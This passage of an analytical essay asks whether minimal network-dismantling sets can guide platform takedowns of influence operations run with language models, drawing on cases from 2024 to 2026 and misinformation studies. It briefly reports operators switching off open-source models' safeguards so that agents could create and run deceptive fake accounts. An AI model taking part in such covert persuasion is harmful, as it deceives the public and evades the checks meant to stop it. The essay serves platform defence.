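# Minimal takedown sets for networks of AI-run fake accounts: can optimal percolation guide platform enforcement?

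## Fake-account networks run by language models, and the idea of a minimal takedown set

Optimal percolation, also called network dismantling, is the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network into small pieces. Researchers have applied it to epidemics, where the nodes are people to vaccinate, and to infrastructure such as power grids. On a social media platform, the nodes are accounts. Some belong to influence operations, which are organized efforts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. The people who run these operations now use large language models for much of the work. A platform that discovers one of these networks must decide which accounts to remove, and dismantling theory suggests that removing a small, well-chosen set might be enough to break up the network.

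An operation account is any account that an influence operation controls, whether a person, a script or a language model does the posting. Its persona is the invented identity it presents. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that targeted Armenians abroad. One of the network's Instagram personas was Ani, a 25-year-old from Berlin and Yerevan who promised honest opinions about Armenia. Meta thinks AI probably generated this persona.

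Meta removes such networks under its policy against coordinated inauthentic behavior, which it defines as "coordinated networks of Meta assets working together to mislead people using false identities". Assets include accounts, Pages and Groups. The policy targets deception and coordination, and Meta says it disregards what the posts argue and whether the operators are foreign. So a post does not break this rule merely because a language model wrote it, nor does a real person break it by sincerely repeating an operation's talking points.

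OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a looser definition. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to shift opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is behind them or what those actors intend. A single fake institute would qualify, so the definition includes operations that have no network for a takedown method to break apart.

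### What language models change

Meta identified some use of generative AI in every influence network in its August 2026 report. A year earlier, it had still regarded this as an occasional tactic of the best-resourced groups. Operators' use ranged from generating a profile photo and doing the rest by hand to building automated pipelines for text, images and video.

In one of Meta's cases, a Russian network of 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts promoted a fabricated think tank, the International Burke Institute. Its operators used AI to make photos of nonexistent analysts and journalists, then made videos in which the same people spoke to the camera. Meta calls these "full-stack synthetic personas". The network attracted few followers, with about 200 accounts following the Pages and about 200 following the Instagram accounts.

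The other network was much larger, with 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Meta traced it to individuals in Israel and believes it worked for paying clients. Its main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organizations and activists. The operators surrounded them with clusters of automated accounts, which used a commercial AI service to write comments relevant to each post and make the main accounts look popular. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed one or more of the Instagram accounts, but some of these followers may have been fake.

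In the Burke case, AI supplied faces and words. In the Israeli case, software also did the posting, following a routine that people had designed. An AI agent can do more of the work itself. It is a language model that can use other software and can plan and carry out a task with many steps, such as opening an account, inventing the persona, picking a conversation to join and writing the reply. News coverage can obscure these differences because "AI-powered" may mean anything from a generated cartoon to a network that mostly runs itself.

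Meta argues that its defenses still work, because it found all of these networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis, which fluent text does little to hide. This is only partly reassuring, because Meta can report only on the networks it found, and any it missed would count against its argument. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

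### Five cases, 2024 to 2026

In an early case, AI helped create fake profiles for a Russian bot farm. On July 9, 2024, the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 accounts on X. According to the department, the Russian state news network RT had developed the bot farm and Russia's Federal Security Service had operated it. The operators posed as Americans in many of the profiles and used the network to promote Russian government positions. The department only searched the accounts. X voluntarily suspended those that remained for breaking its terms of service.

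Two years later Meta removed a network that was far smaller but had a real audience. The August 2026 report describes 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that Meta traced to Iran. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme accounts, some with anti-Republican content, and tagged real journalists and politicians. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. According to a Meta spokesperson cited in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, engagement was "meaningful but limited" and the operators' attempts to arrange collaborations with public figures all failed. Meta says AI generated some of the content but gives no further detail about how it was used.

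The largest count of fake accounts reported in 2026 is also the least detailed. On August 28, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200, or about one in a thousand, were posting in ways that could manipulate debate over American AI and energy policy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Some of the 200 posted AI-generated cartoons of data-center owners growing rich at the public's expense. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) adds that at least two of X's sample images had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI said in that report that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

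So AI made some of the pictures, but nobody has established that AI ran any of the accounts. X did not even describe the content of the other 199,800 accounts. It said that it suspends accounts that violate its authenticity policy, but not how many it had suspended. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X gave no figures for engagement or reach either. Reach here means the number of real users who see or engage with an operation's content. The number of accounts is a poor guide to reach, and on the published figures Meta's 35 Iranian accounts may well have mattered more than X's 200,000.

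Fake accounts run by agents became public knowledge on September 18, 2026, when The New York Times published *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a report on campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel. According to the US officials and security researchers it cited, the operators built agents from Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated the messaging. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this. The same sources also called the campaigns crude.

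*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of the story, adds that in the Iranian campaign the agents' accounts posed as everyday Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, spread anti-Republican views and gathered nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of the year. All of this fits the 35 accounts that Meta removed, and the two descriptions probably concern the same operation, although neither Meta nor the newspaper has said so. If so, it is unresolved why Meta reported AI-made content while the newspaper's sources reported AI-run accounts. The 35 removals are also the firmest takedown figure for any of these campaigns.

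The best evidence that agents ran accounts is confirmation from Maor Sellek, co-founder of the Tel Aviv company IntelEye. Officials attributed one Israeli campaign to IntelEye and said that its agents had created thousands of accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before a national election. Sellek denied running an influence campaign and called the work defensive research. But, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, he confirmed that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given autonomous agents control of them. Only about 1,000 worked, and Sellek said their comments had little success. Sellek and the officials disagree about the purpose of the work, the number of accounts and whether agents created them or IntelEye bought them, but they agree that agents controlled them.

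Open models also make the social media platform the obvious place to intervene. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Times reporters that such models run on private hardware, where no AI company can shut them off. OpenAI can ban a propagandist's ChatGPT account, but a propagandist running a downloaded model has no such account to ban.

In the fifth case, OpenAI did have accounts to ban. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026), covered one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operators ran a supposed research platform on relations between India and Latin America, and employed people in the region who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for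 audio recordings, while the employees wrote much of the platform's published research themselves. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, and they used ChatGPT to help polish the articles and pitch them to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. By contrast, one outlet that ran their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

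OpenAI cut off both operations' access to ChatGPT. The fake journalists' articles did not depend on a network of fake accounts for their audience, and a platform could have deleted every commenting account without affecting the articles. OpenAI said the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Network dismantling is of little use against such campaigns, but it suits operations such as the Israeli "Mother-Child" network, where hundreds of accounts support one another.

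### Graphs, components and dismantling sets

To apply dismantling, an analyst first represents the operation as a graph, in which the nodes are accounts and each link joins two of them. The analyst chooses what a link represents, such as a follow, a reply or a suspicious similarity in behavior. An account's degree is the number of links it has. A component is a group of accounts in which each can be reached from every other along links, and none has a link to an account outside the group. The largest component is the one with the most accounts.

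A hypothetical operation runs 13 accounts. Three are hubs that pose as local news brands, and each hub is linked to three small accounts that comment on its posts. The remaining account, the connector, is linked to every hub and passes material between them. The network has 12 links. Each hub has degree 4, the connector has degree 3, and each of the nine commenters has degree 1. A path of links joins every pair of accounts, so the graph has one component of 13.

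| Accounts removed | Size of largest component | Share of the original 13 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 100% |
| One hub | 9 | 69% |
| The connector | 4 | 31% |
| All three hubs | 1 | 8% |
| The connector and all three hubs | 1 | 8% |

Removing a hub, the account with the most links, cuts off its three commenters but leaves the other nine accounts connected. Removing the connector does more damage even though it has fewer links, because it splits the network into three separate groups of four.

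The removal target t is the largest share of the original network that we choose to let any component contain after the removals. For a graph G with N accounts, a set of accounts S is a dismantling set if the largest component of G without S has at most t × N accounts. The problem is to find a minimal dismantling set, which is one with as few accounts as possible. This is called "optimal percolation" after percolation theory in statistical physics, which studies how a network holds together or falls apart as nodes disappear at random, except that here the nodes are chosen deliberately.

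With a target of one third, the connector alone is the minimal dismantling set for the 13 accounts, since removing it leaves components of 4, under the limit of 4.33. A target of 10% lowers the limit to 1.3, so surviving accounts can have no links to each other, and the minimal set becomes the three hubs, without the connector. An analyst who had begun with the connector, the best single removal, would still have had to remove all three hubs, making four removals instead of three.

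The value of removing one account depends on which others are removed with it, so picking the best account at each step does not reliably lead to the best set. A computer can quickly check a proposed set by deleting its accounts, following the remaining links and measuring the largest component. Showing that no smaller set would work is much harder. A network of 1,000 accounts contains about 3 × 10^41 sets of 20, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly 10^25 years to check them all.

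Clever methods can skip most of those sets, but nobody knows one that is fast on every graph. The dismantling problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Under the strict target in the example, where no two linked accounts may survive, dismantling is the same as vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every link. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that deciding whether a vertex cover of a given size exists is among the hardest problems in NP. A fast method for dismantling every graph would therefore make every problem in NP fast to solve, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

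NP-hardness limits platforms less in practice than the label suggests, because it concerns the worst case and some graphs are easy. The 13-account network has no loops, and efficient exact methods exist for loop-free graphs. Small networks are manageable whatever their shape. A network of 35 accounts, the size of Meta's Iranian case, has about 34 billion possible subsets, which an ordinary computer could check in a day or so. For networks of many thousands of accounts, analysts generally use approximate methods such as Collective Influence, which scores each account by its own links and those of accounts a fixed distance away. These methods produce sets that meet the target, but usually without proof that they are the smallest, so a "minimal" set for a large network often means the smallest that anyone has found. If the method returns 52 accounts when 50 would have been enough, the platform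 suspends two more than it had to.

A more basic objection is that platforms do not normally look for a small set. Meta takes down every account, Page and Group that it can tie to an operation. It then keeps removing whatever it can connect to those networks, because operators come back, as those behind the Russian campaign Doppelganger have done. X did much the same in 2024 when it suspended all the remaining accounts named in the court documents on the Russian bot farm. Either company would remove all 13 accounts in the example if it had evidence against each. Dismantling with a target of one third would remove only the connector, leaving three hubs and nine commenters cut off from one another but still posting to the same followers.

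## Deciding what the takedown should achieve

Removing the connector would split the 13-account network but do almost nothing to stop people from seeing the posts, so whether it succeeds depends on the platform's goal. People discussing takedowns often conflate three goals: breaking the links among operation accounts (fragmentation), reducing the amount of bad content, and reducing reach.

A made-up example shows how much these goals can differ. Suppose the 13 accounts publish 1,000 posts and comments a week: 10 from the connector, 30 from each hub, 500 from one very busy commenter and 50 from each of the other eight. One hub has 9,000 real followers, the other two have 500 each, and no one follows more than one hub. No real user follows the connector or the commenters. The platform can remove one account.

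| Account removed | Largest component | Posts left per week | Real followers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The connector | 4 | 990 | 10,000 |
| The busiest commenter | 12 | 500 | 10,000 |
| The most-followed hub | 9 | 970 | 1,000 |

The connector is the best choice for fragmentation, the busy commenter for content and the popular hub for reach.

Fragmentation is the hardest goal to justify on its own. In an epidemic, breaking up the network protects people directly because the links carry the disease. Links among an operation's accounts mostly carry fake popularity, such as the comments that automated "Children" left for their "Mother" accounts in Meta's Israeli case. Cutting those links helps if the operation depends on that support, but an operator or program can still send the same instructions to every surviving account, because the instructions don't have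 to travel through follows or replies.

Content and reach are easier to defend as goals but hard to measure. "Content" can mean the number of distinct articles or claims in circulation, or the volume of posts and reposts. Removing 90% of an article's reposts reduces the volume but leaves the article in circulation. Reach can't simply be added up across accounts, because their followers may overlap. If two hubs have the same 5,000 followers, removing one leaves all 5,000 exposed to the other.

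### Accounts that connect and accounts that spread

Flaviano Morone and Hernán Makse, the physicists who devised Collective Influence, wrote, with caveats, as if the nodes that hold a network together were also its best spreaders. Other researchers adopted this idea with fewer caveats. Radicchi and Castellano (2016), in *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, tested the idea on 51 real-world networks.

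The researchers used Collective Influence and one other dismantling algorithm to find "superblockers", the nodes whose removal breaks up a network. They used a separate algorithm to find "superspreaders", the starting nodes from which a simulated cascade travels furthest. In the simulation, each newly activated node gets one chance to activate each of its neighbors, with a fixed probability. The two sets generally had few nodes in common. Cascades that began at the superblockers often reached fewer nodes than those that began at the same number of random nodes. Starting from the nodes with the most links generally worked better than starting from the superblockers. The result held when the researchers halved or doubled the activation probability.

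This matters for takedowns because an influence operation's posts start at its own accounts. Superblockers are the right nodes to immunize against an outbreak that could start anywhere. Removing one of the operation's accounts, however, takes away a source of posts as well as a node that passes them on, and the nodes most important for passing posts on are seldom the best sources. The experiment compared starting points and did not estimate how much deleting them would reduce the operation's reach.

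Content and fragmentation can diverge just as sharply. In *Effectiveness of dismantling strategies on moderated vs. unmoderated online social platforms*, Artime, D'Andrea and colleagues (2020) ran one of the few tests on social media that tracked the largest component. They used about 45 million tweets and 450,000 posts from Gab, an essentially unmoderated platform, all mentioning Donald Trump in 2018. They linked users who replied to or mentioned each other, then deleted users in different orders.

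The networks broke up fairly quickly when the researchers repeatedly deleted the user with the most links, recounting after each deletion. For the reply networks, they also deleted users in order of how emotional their posts were, using emotion as a stand-in for inflammatory content. They had to delete practically everyone this way before the largest component fell apart, because the most emotional users had few links. When they skipped users with only one link, the share they had to delete fell by about 45% on Gab and 40% on Twitter.

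For a platform that wants less inflammatory content, the failure to fragment the network is an advantage. Artime and colleagues point out that the platform could remove a great deal of extreme material while leaving everyone else able to talk to one another. But they studied ordinary users, and a platform has no reason to preserve conversation among fake accounts.

How much reach a takedown can cut differs between operations. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) examined 19 retweet networks from state-backed campaigns. Operation accounts made up from under 1% to 51% of the users in these networks, and their simulated influence also varied widely.

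Removing a few accounts may also achieve less than their number suggests. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how 49,331 tweets spread during the 2019 UK election campaign. Coordinated accounts, which had unusually similar retweeting habits, had retweeted all of these tweets but written none of them. Once coordinated accounts made up about 50% of a retweet cascade, adding more of them brought no further contact with other users. If that pattern also holds in reverse, removing a few coordinated accounts from a cascade dominated by such accounts might not reduce its reach. Removing every coordinated account would still have left the original tweets online, because other people wrote them.

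### "Dismantling" with no test of fragmentation

Misinformation researchers usually use "dismantling" to mean ranking accounts by some measure, deleting them from the top down and counting the content that is left. *If It Looks Like a User* (2026), a study that simulates social media users, still does this by tracking the remaining reshares of low-quality content as users are removed. This test does not measure the largest component. If ten removals eliminate a third of the misinformation, we learn that a few accounts were responsible for much of it, but not whether the network broke apart.

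The mathematics is different too, and often much easier. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2022) scores each account by dividing the number of retweets its low-credibility posts received by the total for all such posts. Each retweet belongs to exactly one original author, so the scores add up, without the interdependence that makes optimal percolation hard. The best ten accounts to remove are therefore the ten with the highest scores, which a computer can find by sorting a list.

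It returns when the aim is to eliminate distinct articles, because an article stays in circulation until the last account sharing it is gone.

The older results come from Twitter, which has since changed substantially. In *Anatomy of an online misinformation network*, Shao, Hui and colleagues (2018) studied 227,363 accounts that shared links to unreliable websites in the six months before the 2016 US election. They disconnected accounts one at a time, using four different rankings, and counted the retweets and distinct links that remained. Disconnecting about ten of the most-retweeted accounts greatly reduced both. Disconnecting the accounts that retweeted others most had little effect, and the researchers concluded that the network could withstand the loss of bots and other prolific accounts in its core.

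By analogy, an operation's hundreds of automated commenters may matter less than the few accounts they promote. But the most-retweeted accounts in 2016 included those of the broadcaster Alex Jones and his site Infowars, which were not fake personas. Shao and colleagues suggested using the ranking to decide which accounts to review first, and explicitly did not propose suspending accounts for being widely retweeted.

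Pierri, Artoni and Ceri (2019), in *Investigating Italian disinformation spreading on Twitter*, repeated the exercise on 354,746 tweets that 23,243 users posted in the five months before the 2019 European elections. The tweets linked to 16,867 articles on disinformation websites. The best accounts to remove depended on what the researchers counted:

| What remains | Best accounts to remove | Result |
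|---|---|---|
| Links between users | Those with the highest out-degree, a count of outgoing links | A few hundred accounted for 90% of interactions |
| Tweets | Heavy retweeters | A few thousand accounted for over 75% of tweets |
| Distinct articles | No efficient choice | Articles fell almost in line with the number of users removed |

Pierri and colleagues write that removing the few hundred accounts "promptly disconnects the network", but they measured the remaining links, not the size of the largest component. A network can lose 90% of its interactions and still stay connected through the other 10%. The near-linear fall in articles is more sobering, because it means a platform could eliminate all of the articles only by blocking the whole network.

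Heavy retweeters were the best targets in the Italian study but poor ones in the American study. Part of the difference probably comes from how the effect of removing accounts was measured. A count of tweets attributes each retweet to the user who shared it, whereas if retweet links are counted, removing the original author also removes every retweet of that author's posts.

These two studies ranked accounts with hindsight, but a platform has to act on what it knows at the time. DeVerna and colleagues therefore ranked 47,012 accounts on their behavior in January and February 2020 and measured how much low-credibility content removing them would have prevented over the next eight months. The measures that worked best were the number of retweets an account had received and its h-index, which is borrowed from the assessment of scholars. An account's h-index is the largest number h such that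 at least h of its low-credibility posts each drew at least h retweets.

Removing the top ten accounts by h-index would have eliminated 34.6% of later retweets of low-credibility content, compared with 38.1% under a perfect forecast. The top 1,000 accounted for 73% to 78%, depending on the measure, compared with a maximum of 81%. Ranking by follower count missed the worst offenders, since the ten most-followed accounts contributed almost none of these retweets. Ranking by how automated an account seemed was even worse, leaving most of the content in place after more than 2,000 removals.

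About 13% of the later retweets went to accounts that had created no such posts in the first two months, so no ranking could have caught them. An operation that opens accounts by the hundred could increase that share.

Two more recent studies using pandemic-era data reach similar conclusions. In *Unmasking Superspreaders*, Kramer, Greve and colleagues (2026) compared 27 ways of ranking 7,043 accounts whose conspiracy-related tweets circulated on Twitter, now X, in 2020. Removing the top 0.1% by h-index took out seven accounts, all of which the researchers classed as human. Those seven accounted for 12.35% of the conspiracy-related tweets, close to the best possible 13.43%. Unlike DeVerna and colleagues, they ranked the accounts and tested the removals on the same data, so the result describes how concentrated the tweets were rather than predicting the effect of future removals.

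In *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2025) forecast which users would spread the most misinformation. Using Italian tweets about vaccines from December 2020 to October 2021, they ranked users on the first 80% of reshares and tested the rankings on the rest. Removing the top ten users eliminated up to 45.8% of low-credibility reshares. The best simple measure was an h-index that gave more weight to recent activity.

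They also trained a model to rank users by combining several kinds of behavior, and examined what drove the rankings. Writing posts that others reshared widely mattered most for the top ten users. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, heavy resharing mattered most, and signs of coordination counted for more than they had at the top. Anyone using such a ranking to find an influence operation is therefore likely to see popular authors first, with coordinated accounts further down the list.

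The newest data come from the first months of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, found 541 accounts that behaved suspiciously alike. The accounts already formed 11 separate groups, with no hub whose removal would have disabled the rest, so much of the fragmentation a platform might seek already existed. The researchers judged 12 of the groups' 191 most amplified posts to be misleading. Together, 178 of the accounts had retweeted those 12 posts 237 times.

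Removing the nine accounts that had most often retweeted the misleading posts eliminated 18.6% of those retweets and all coordinated support for five of the posts. Removing 30 accounts eliminated 37.1% of the retweets, but still only five posts lost all their coordinated support. When the accounts removed were instead those that had most often retweeted any of the 191 posts, no misleading post lost all its coordinated support. A platform that didn't know which posts were misleading would therefore have removed the wrong accounts.

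Even the success with five posts is weak evidence that small takedown sets work. One of the 11 groups had eight members, all of whom had retweeted the same five posts, and these appear to be eight of the nine accounts removed. If so, the posts lost their support because the takedown removed an entire group.

Most of this evidence dates from 2016 to 2021, before language models could run personas, and it mostly concerns real people with large audiences. Twitter has since changed owners and laid off much of its moderation staff. Whether operations run by AI agents are equally top-heavy is an open question. A "Mother-Child" design has obvious top accounts, but an operator could instead spread the same output evenly over hundreds of agents, so that removing any ten would make little difference.

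### When a small set is worth wanting

A platform that has confirmed every account in an operation has little reason to look for a small set. Let S be the set of accounts it removes, H(S) the harm that remains on its chosen measure, and c the cost of removing one account. It wants to minimize

H(S) + c × |S|,

where |S| is the number of accounts removed. At the moment of removal, taking out one more operation account cannot enlarge the largest component, add posts or add followers, so H(S) never rises. If c is zero, nothing beats removing them all. Sparing an account makes sense only if it would do less harm than its removal would cost.

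For a confirmed fake account, c is close to zero. Kramer and colleagues argue that bots have no right to free expression, so platforms can suspend them permanently without side effects, but must carefully weigh restrictions on human users. That is reasonable once a platform is sure an account is fake. However, they labeled 918 of 7,043 accounts as bots because a classifier scored them above 0.4, which is a much weaker basis for permanent suspension than evidence that ties an account to an operator.

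Full removal has other advantages. It does at least as well as any partial removal on all three goals, so the platform does not risk choosing the wrong goal. It also leaves the operator no established accounts to reconnect. In the 13-account example, the nine commenters, if left online, could begin promoting a new hub the same day. A platform that knowingly left fake accounts online because they were mathematically unimportant would also have a hard time explaining this to the people those accounts later deceived. Full removal still cannot recall material that real users have already copied.

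So the case for a small set depends on something limiting how many accounts a platform can remove. The most obvious limit is investigators' time. If reviewing an account took ten minutes, checking the 200,000 suspected accounts that X announced in August 2026 would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of one person's work. But investigators would spend that time confirming accounts, and removing them afterwards is almost instant. A shortage of investigators is therefore a reason to review the most important accounts first, as Shao and colleagues suggested, and then continue through the rest.

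A minimal dismantling set is also not an ideal queue for that review. Dismantling algorithms look for a set that works as a whole and, as Radicchi and Castellano note, do not choose its members in any special order. An investigator who gets through half the set before the election may achieve much less than half the benefit. Ranking accounts by the harm each removal would prevent is safer when the work might stop at any time.

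Uncertainty about which accounts belong to real people is a stronger reason to remove fewer accounts. If 5% of 1,000 suspected accounts belong to real people, removing all of them would silence 50 people. Removing 40 would silence two, if the same share of those 40 were real. That share could be higher, because a real person who talks to several parts of an operation can look like a connector, and dismantling algorithms tend to select connectors.

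In the wartime data, Elmas and colleagues concluded that most of their 11 groups were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian campaigning, so treating coordination as proof of harm would have misjudged most of them. Removing a small set of accounts limits the number of errors, but being in that set is not evidence against an account. The better response is constrained dismantling, in which the platform may remove only confirmed operation accounts, perhaps alongside milder measures for the rest. For accounts lower in their ranking, Verdolotti and colleagues suggest limiting sharing and reducing exposure in recommendations.

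Legal duties and appeals also add work to each removal. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, generally requires platforms to give suspended users reasons and a way to complain. Verdolotti and colleagues want rankings like theirs to support human moderators, with audits and appeals, rather than trigger automatic suspensions. But much of the evidence against a confirmed network applies to all its accounts, so preparing 1,000 cases should take far less than 1,000 times the work of preparing one. Doubtful accounts require the most work, and the platform should hesitate to remove those anyway.

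Finally, investigators may want to leave part of a network running to watch it and identify the people behind it. Dismantling works against this, because removing the best-connected accounts alerts the operator and destroys the links that investigators hoped to follow. If watching is worthwhile, it makes more sense to leave the whole network alone for a short, fixed period and then remove all of it. Something similar happened in 2024, when US authorities searched the Russian bot farm before X suspended the remaining accounts. Waiting leaves real users exposed, which is hard to accept if the operation has a large audience or an election is close.

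The limits most likely to matter are therefore lack of time and uncertainty about which accounts are fake. Neither is a reason to spare an account the platform has already confirmed as fake. When a platform does have to choose among accounts, its goal determines what it should minimize and where it should look first.

| Goal | Quantity to minimize | Accounts to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Break the links among operation accounts | Size of the largest component | Those whose joint removal splits the network |
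| Cut the volume of bad content | Posts and reposts remaining | Authors who attract the most reposts, then heavy reposters |
| Eliminate particular claims or articles | Distinct items still in circulation | Every account that shares the item |
| Cut reach | Distinct real users still exposed | Those with large audiences that no surviving operation account also reaches |

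## Choosing which links between accounts to map

In the 13-account example, the 12 links were given. A real platform has only records of what accounts did, such as who followed whom and who posted what at which second, and an analyst has to decide which of those records count as links. Two analysts studying the same operation can draw networks so different that removing a single account breaks up one, while the other stays connected until almost all its accounts are removed.

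A platform might map an interaction network, which links accounts that have made visible contact, or a coordination network, which links accounts that behave suspiciously alike even if they have never been in contact.

### Interaction networks

To build an interaction network, the analyst picks a type of contact and a period, such as all replies in March. Every account that took part becomes a node. A link runs from the account that replied to the account it answered, and its weight increases with each further reply. Basic dismantling algorithms ignore both direction and weight, so the analyst often discards them at the end.

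Follows have become a poor guide to who sees whose posts. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that at least half of the posts in X's "For You" feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow. On Instagram, people spend only 7% of their time on content from friends. Replies are a more dependable record of contact, since each one names the account it answers, although the contact may well be hostile.

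Reposts are the most popular links to map and the most misleading. Suppose account A publishes a post, B reposts it, and C sees B's repost and reposts that. The post traveled from A to B to C, but Twitter's data list A as the source of both reposts (*Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model*, 2024). However long the real chain was, the resulting map is a star, with the original author in the middle and everyone else attached directly to that author.

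DeVerna and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 10,000 Twitter posts from around the 2022 US midterm elections and 4,710 Bluesky posts from March 2024, along with their reposts. For every repost, they guessed which earlier poster the user had probably seen, favoring accounts that had many followers or had posted recently. They then ranked accounts by the reposts they had prompted, both in the raw data and in the chains rebuilt from these guesses. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical, was between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter and between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky, depending on the settings.

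Nobody knows the true paths, so the rebuilt chains aren't necessarily more accurate. But a star is the easiest network to dismantle, so an analyst who uses raw repost data will tend to find small dismantling sets whether or not the posts spread that way. The star doesn't show well who exposed whom, but it does correctly show what disappears when a platform removes an author, because the reposts are removed with the original.

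### Coordination networks

To build a coordination network, an analyst starts with a table with a row for each account and a column for each item accounts might share, such as a URL, a hashtag or a reposted post. Each cell records how many times the account used the item. Two accounts are linked if they used at least one of the same items, and the weight of the link measures how similar their rows are.

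The usual measure is cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical habits. If no account repeats a URL and every URL counts equally, it is the number of URLs both accounts posted divided by the square root of the product of their totals. For example, if one account posted 4 URLs, another posted 9, and 3 were the same, their similarity is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. Analysts normally give rare items more weight, since two accounts that both post an obscure page are more suspicious than two that both post the day's biggest news story.

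Many analysts also require the accounts to act within a set time of each other. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested limits from ten seconds to one day on reposts from 14 real operations. Short limits often produced groups made up almost entirely of operation accounts, but in a few campaigns such groups hardly ever appeared. Longer limits detected slower coordination but also included ordinary users who had reposted the same things. In one Chinese campaign, the average number of groups per time window rose from 2.9 at ten seconds to 576 at one day.

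The last steps are to drop the weak links and look for clusters, which may be whole components or groups of accounts with many more links among themselves than to other accounts.

Platform staff can add links that outsiders can't see, such as those between accounts that log in from the same device or internet address, or one after another every morning. These signals are especially useful against AI-run accounts, because a language model can vary the wording of posts without changing the devices, addresses or login times behind them. They don't prove that the same operator runs the accounts, since a university or mobile network can put thousands of strangers behind one address.

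Outsiders used to have one signal of this sort, the name of the app behind each tweet, which Twitter included in its data. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) used it to study 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. In a detection test on 26 campaigns with known members, adding the app to five other signals raised the median score from 0.56 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. X has since removed the app name from the data it provides.

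Linking accounts by the apps they used also produced some false leads. One group of 105 accounts contained members of both a Russian and a Venezuelan operation, apparently because both operations used the same commercial service, Twibble, to automate their posts. A platform that split this group in two would not have disrupted either operation.

### One operation, two answers

Suppose an operation has 200 accounts. One of them, the leader, posts URLs from a fake news site. The other 199 repost the leader and also share the same URLs in their own posts, but never interact with each other. The platform wants to remove enough accounts that no connected component has more than 20 accounts, or 10% of the original network.

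| | Repost network | Shared-URL network |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts have a link if | One reposted the other | Both posted the same URLs |
| Shape | Star | Complete graph, with every pair linked |
| Number of links | 199 | 19,900 |
| Smallest dismantling set | 1 account, the leader | Any 180 accounts |
| Largest component afterwards | 1 | 20 |

In the shared-URL network, each of the 200 accounts is linked to the 199 others, which makes 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 links. The accounts that survive a removal are all still linked to one another, so the platform has to keep removing accounts until only 20 are left. No algorithm can do better here than choosing accounts at random. In the repost network, the answer is obvious without an algorithm, so in both networks the analyst's choice of links determined the result.

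The two takedowns also have different effects. Taking down the leader of the repost network removes the posts that the other accounts were amplifying, so the broken links represent amplification that has stopped. The 199 remaining accounts can still publish the URLs themselves.

A link in the shared-URL network is only an analyst's inference that two accounts behave alike. Panayiotou and colleagues make the same point about their repost data, where links represent similar behavior rather than social ties or direct contact. Such a link carries no messages, so cutting it doesn't interrupt communication. If one account resembles two otherwise separate groups, removing it splits the component only in the analyst's map. The 180 removals have an effect only because 180 fewer accounts are posting.

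Fragmenting a network therefore makes sense only if it is an interaction network and contact between the accounts matters to the operation. A coordination network is more useful for finding an operation's members.

### Where to set the cutoff

Coordination networks also depend on the similarity below which the analyst chooses to drop a link. Suppose the 200 accounts instead work in ten teams of 20. Teammates have a similarity of 0.9. Accounts on different teams have a similarity of 0.6 because they all push the same slogans, except for one account that helps every team and has a similarity of 0.75 with every account outside its own team.

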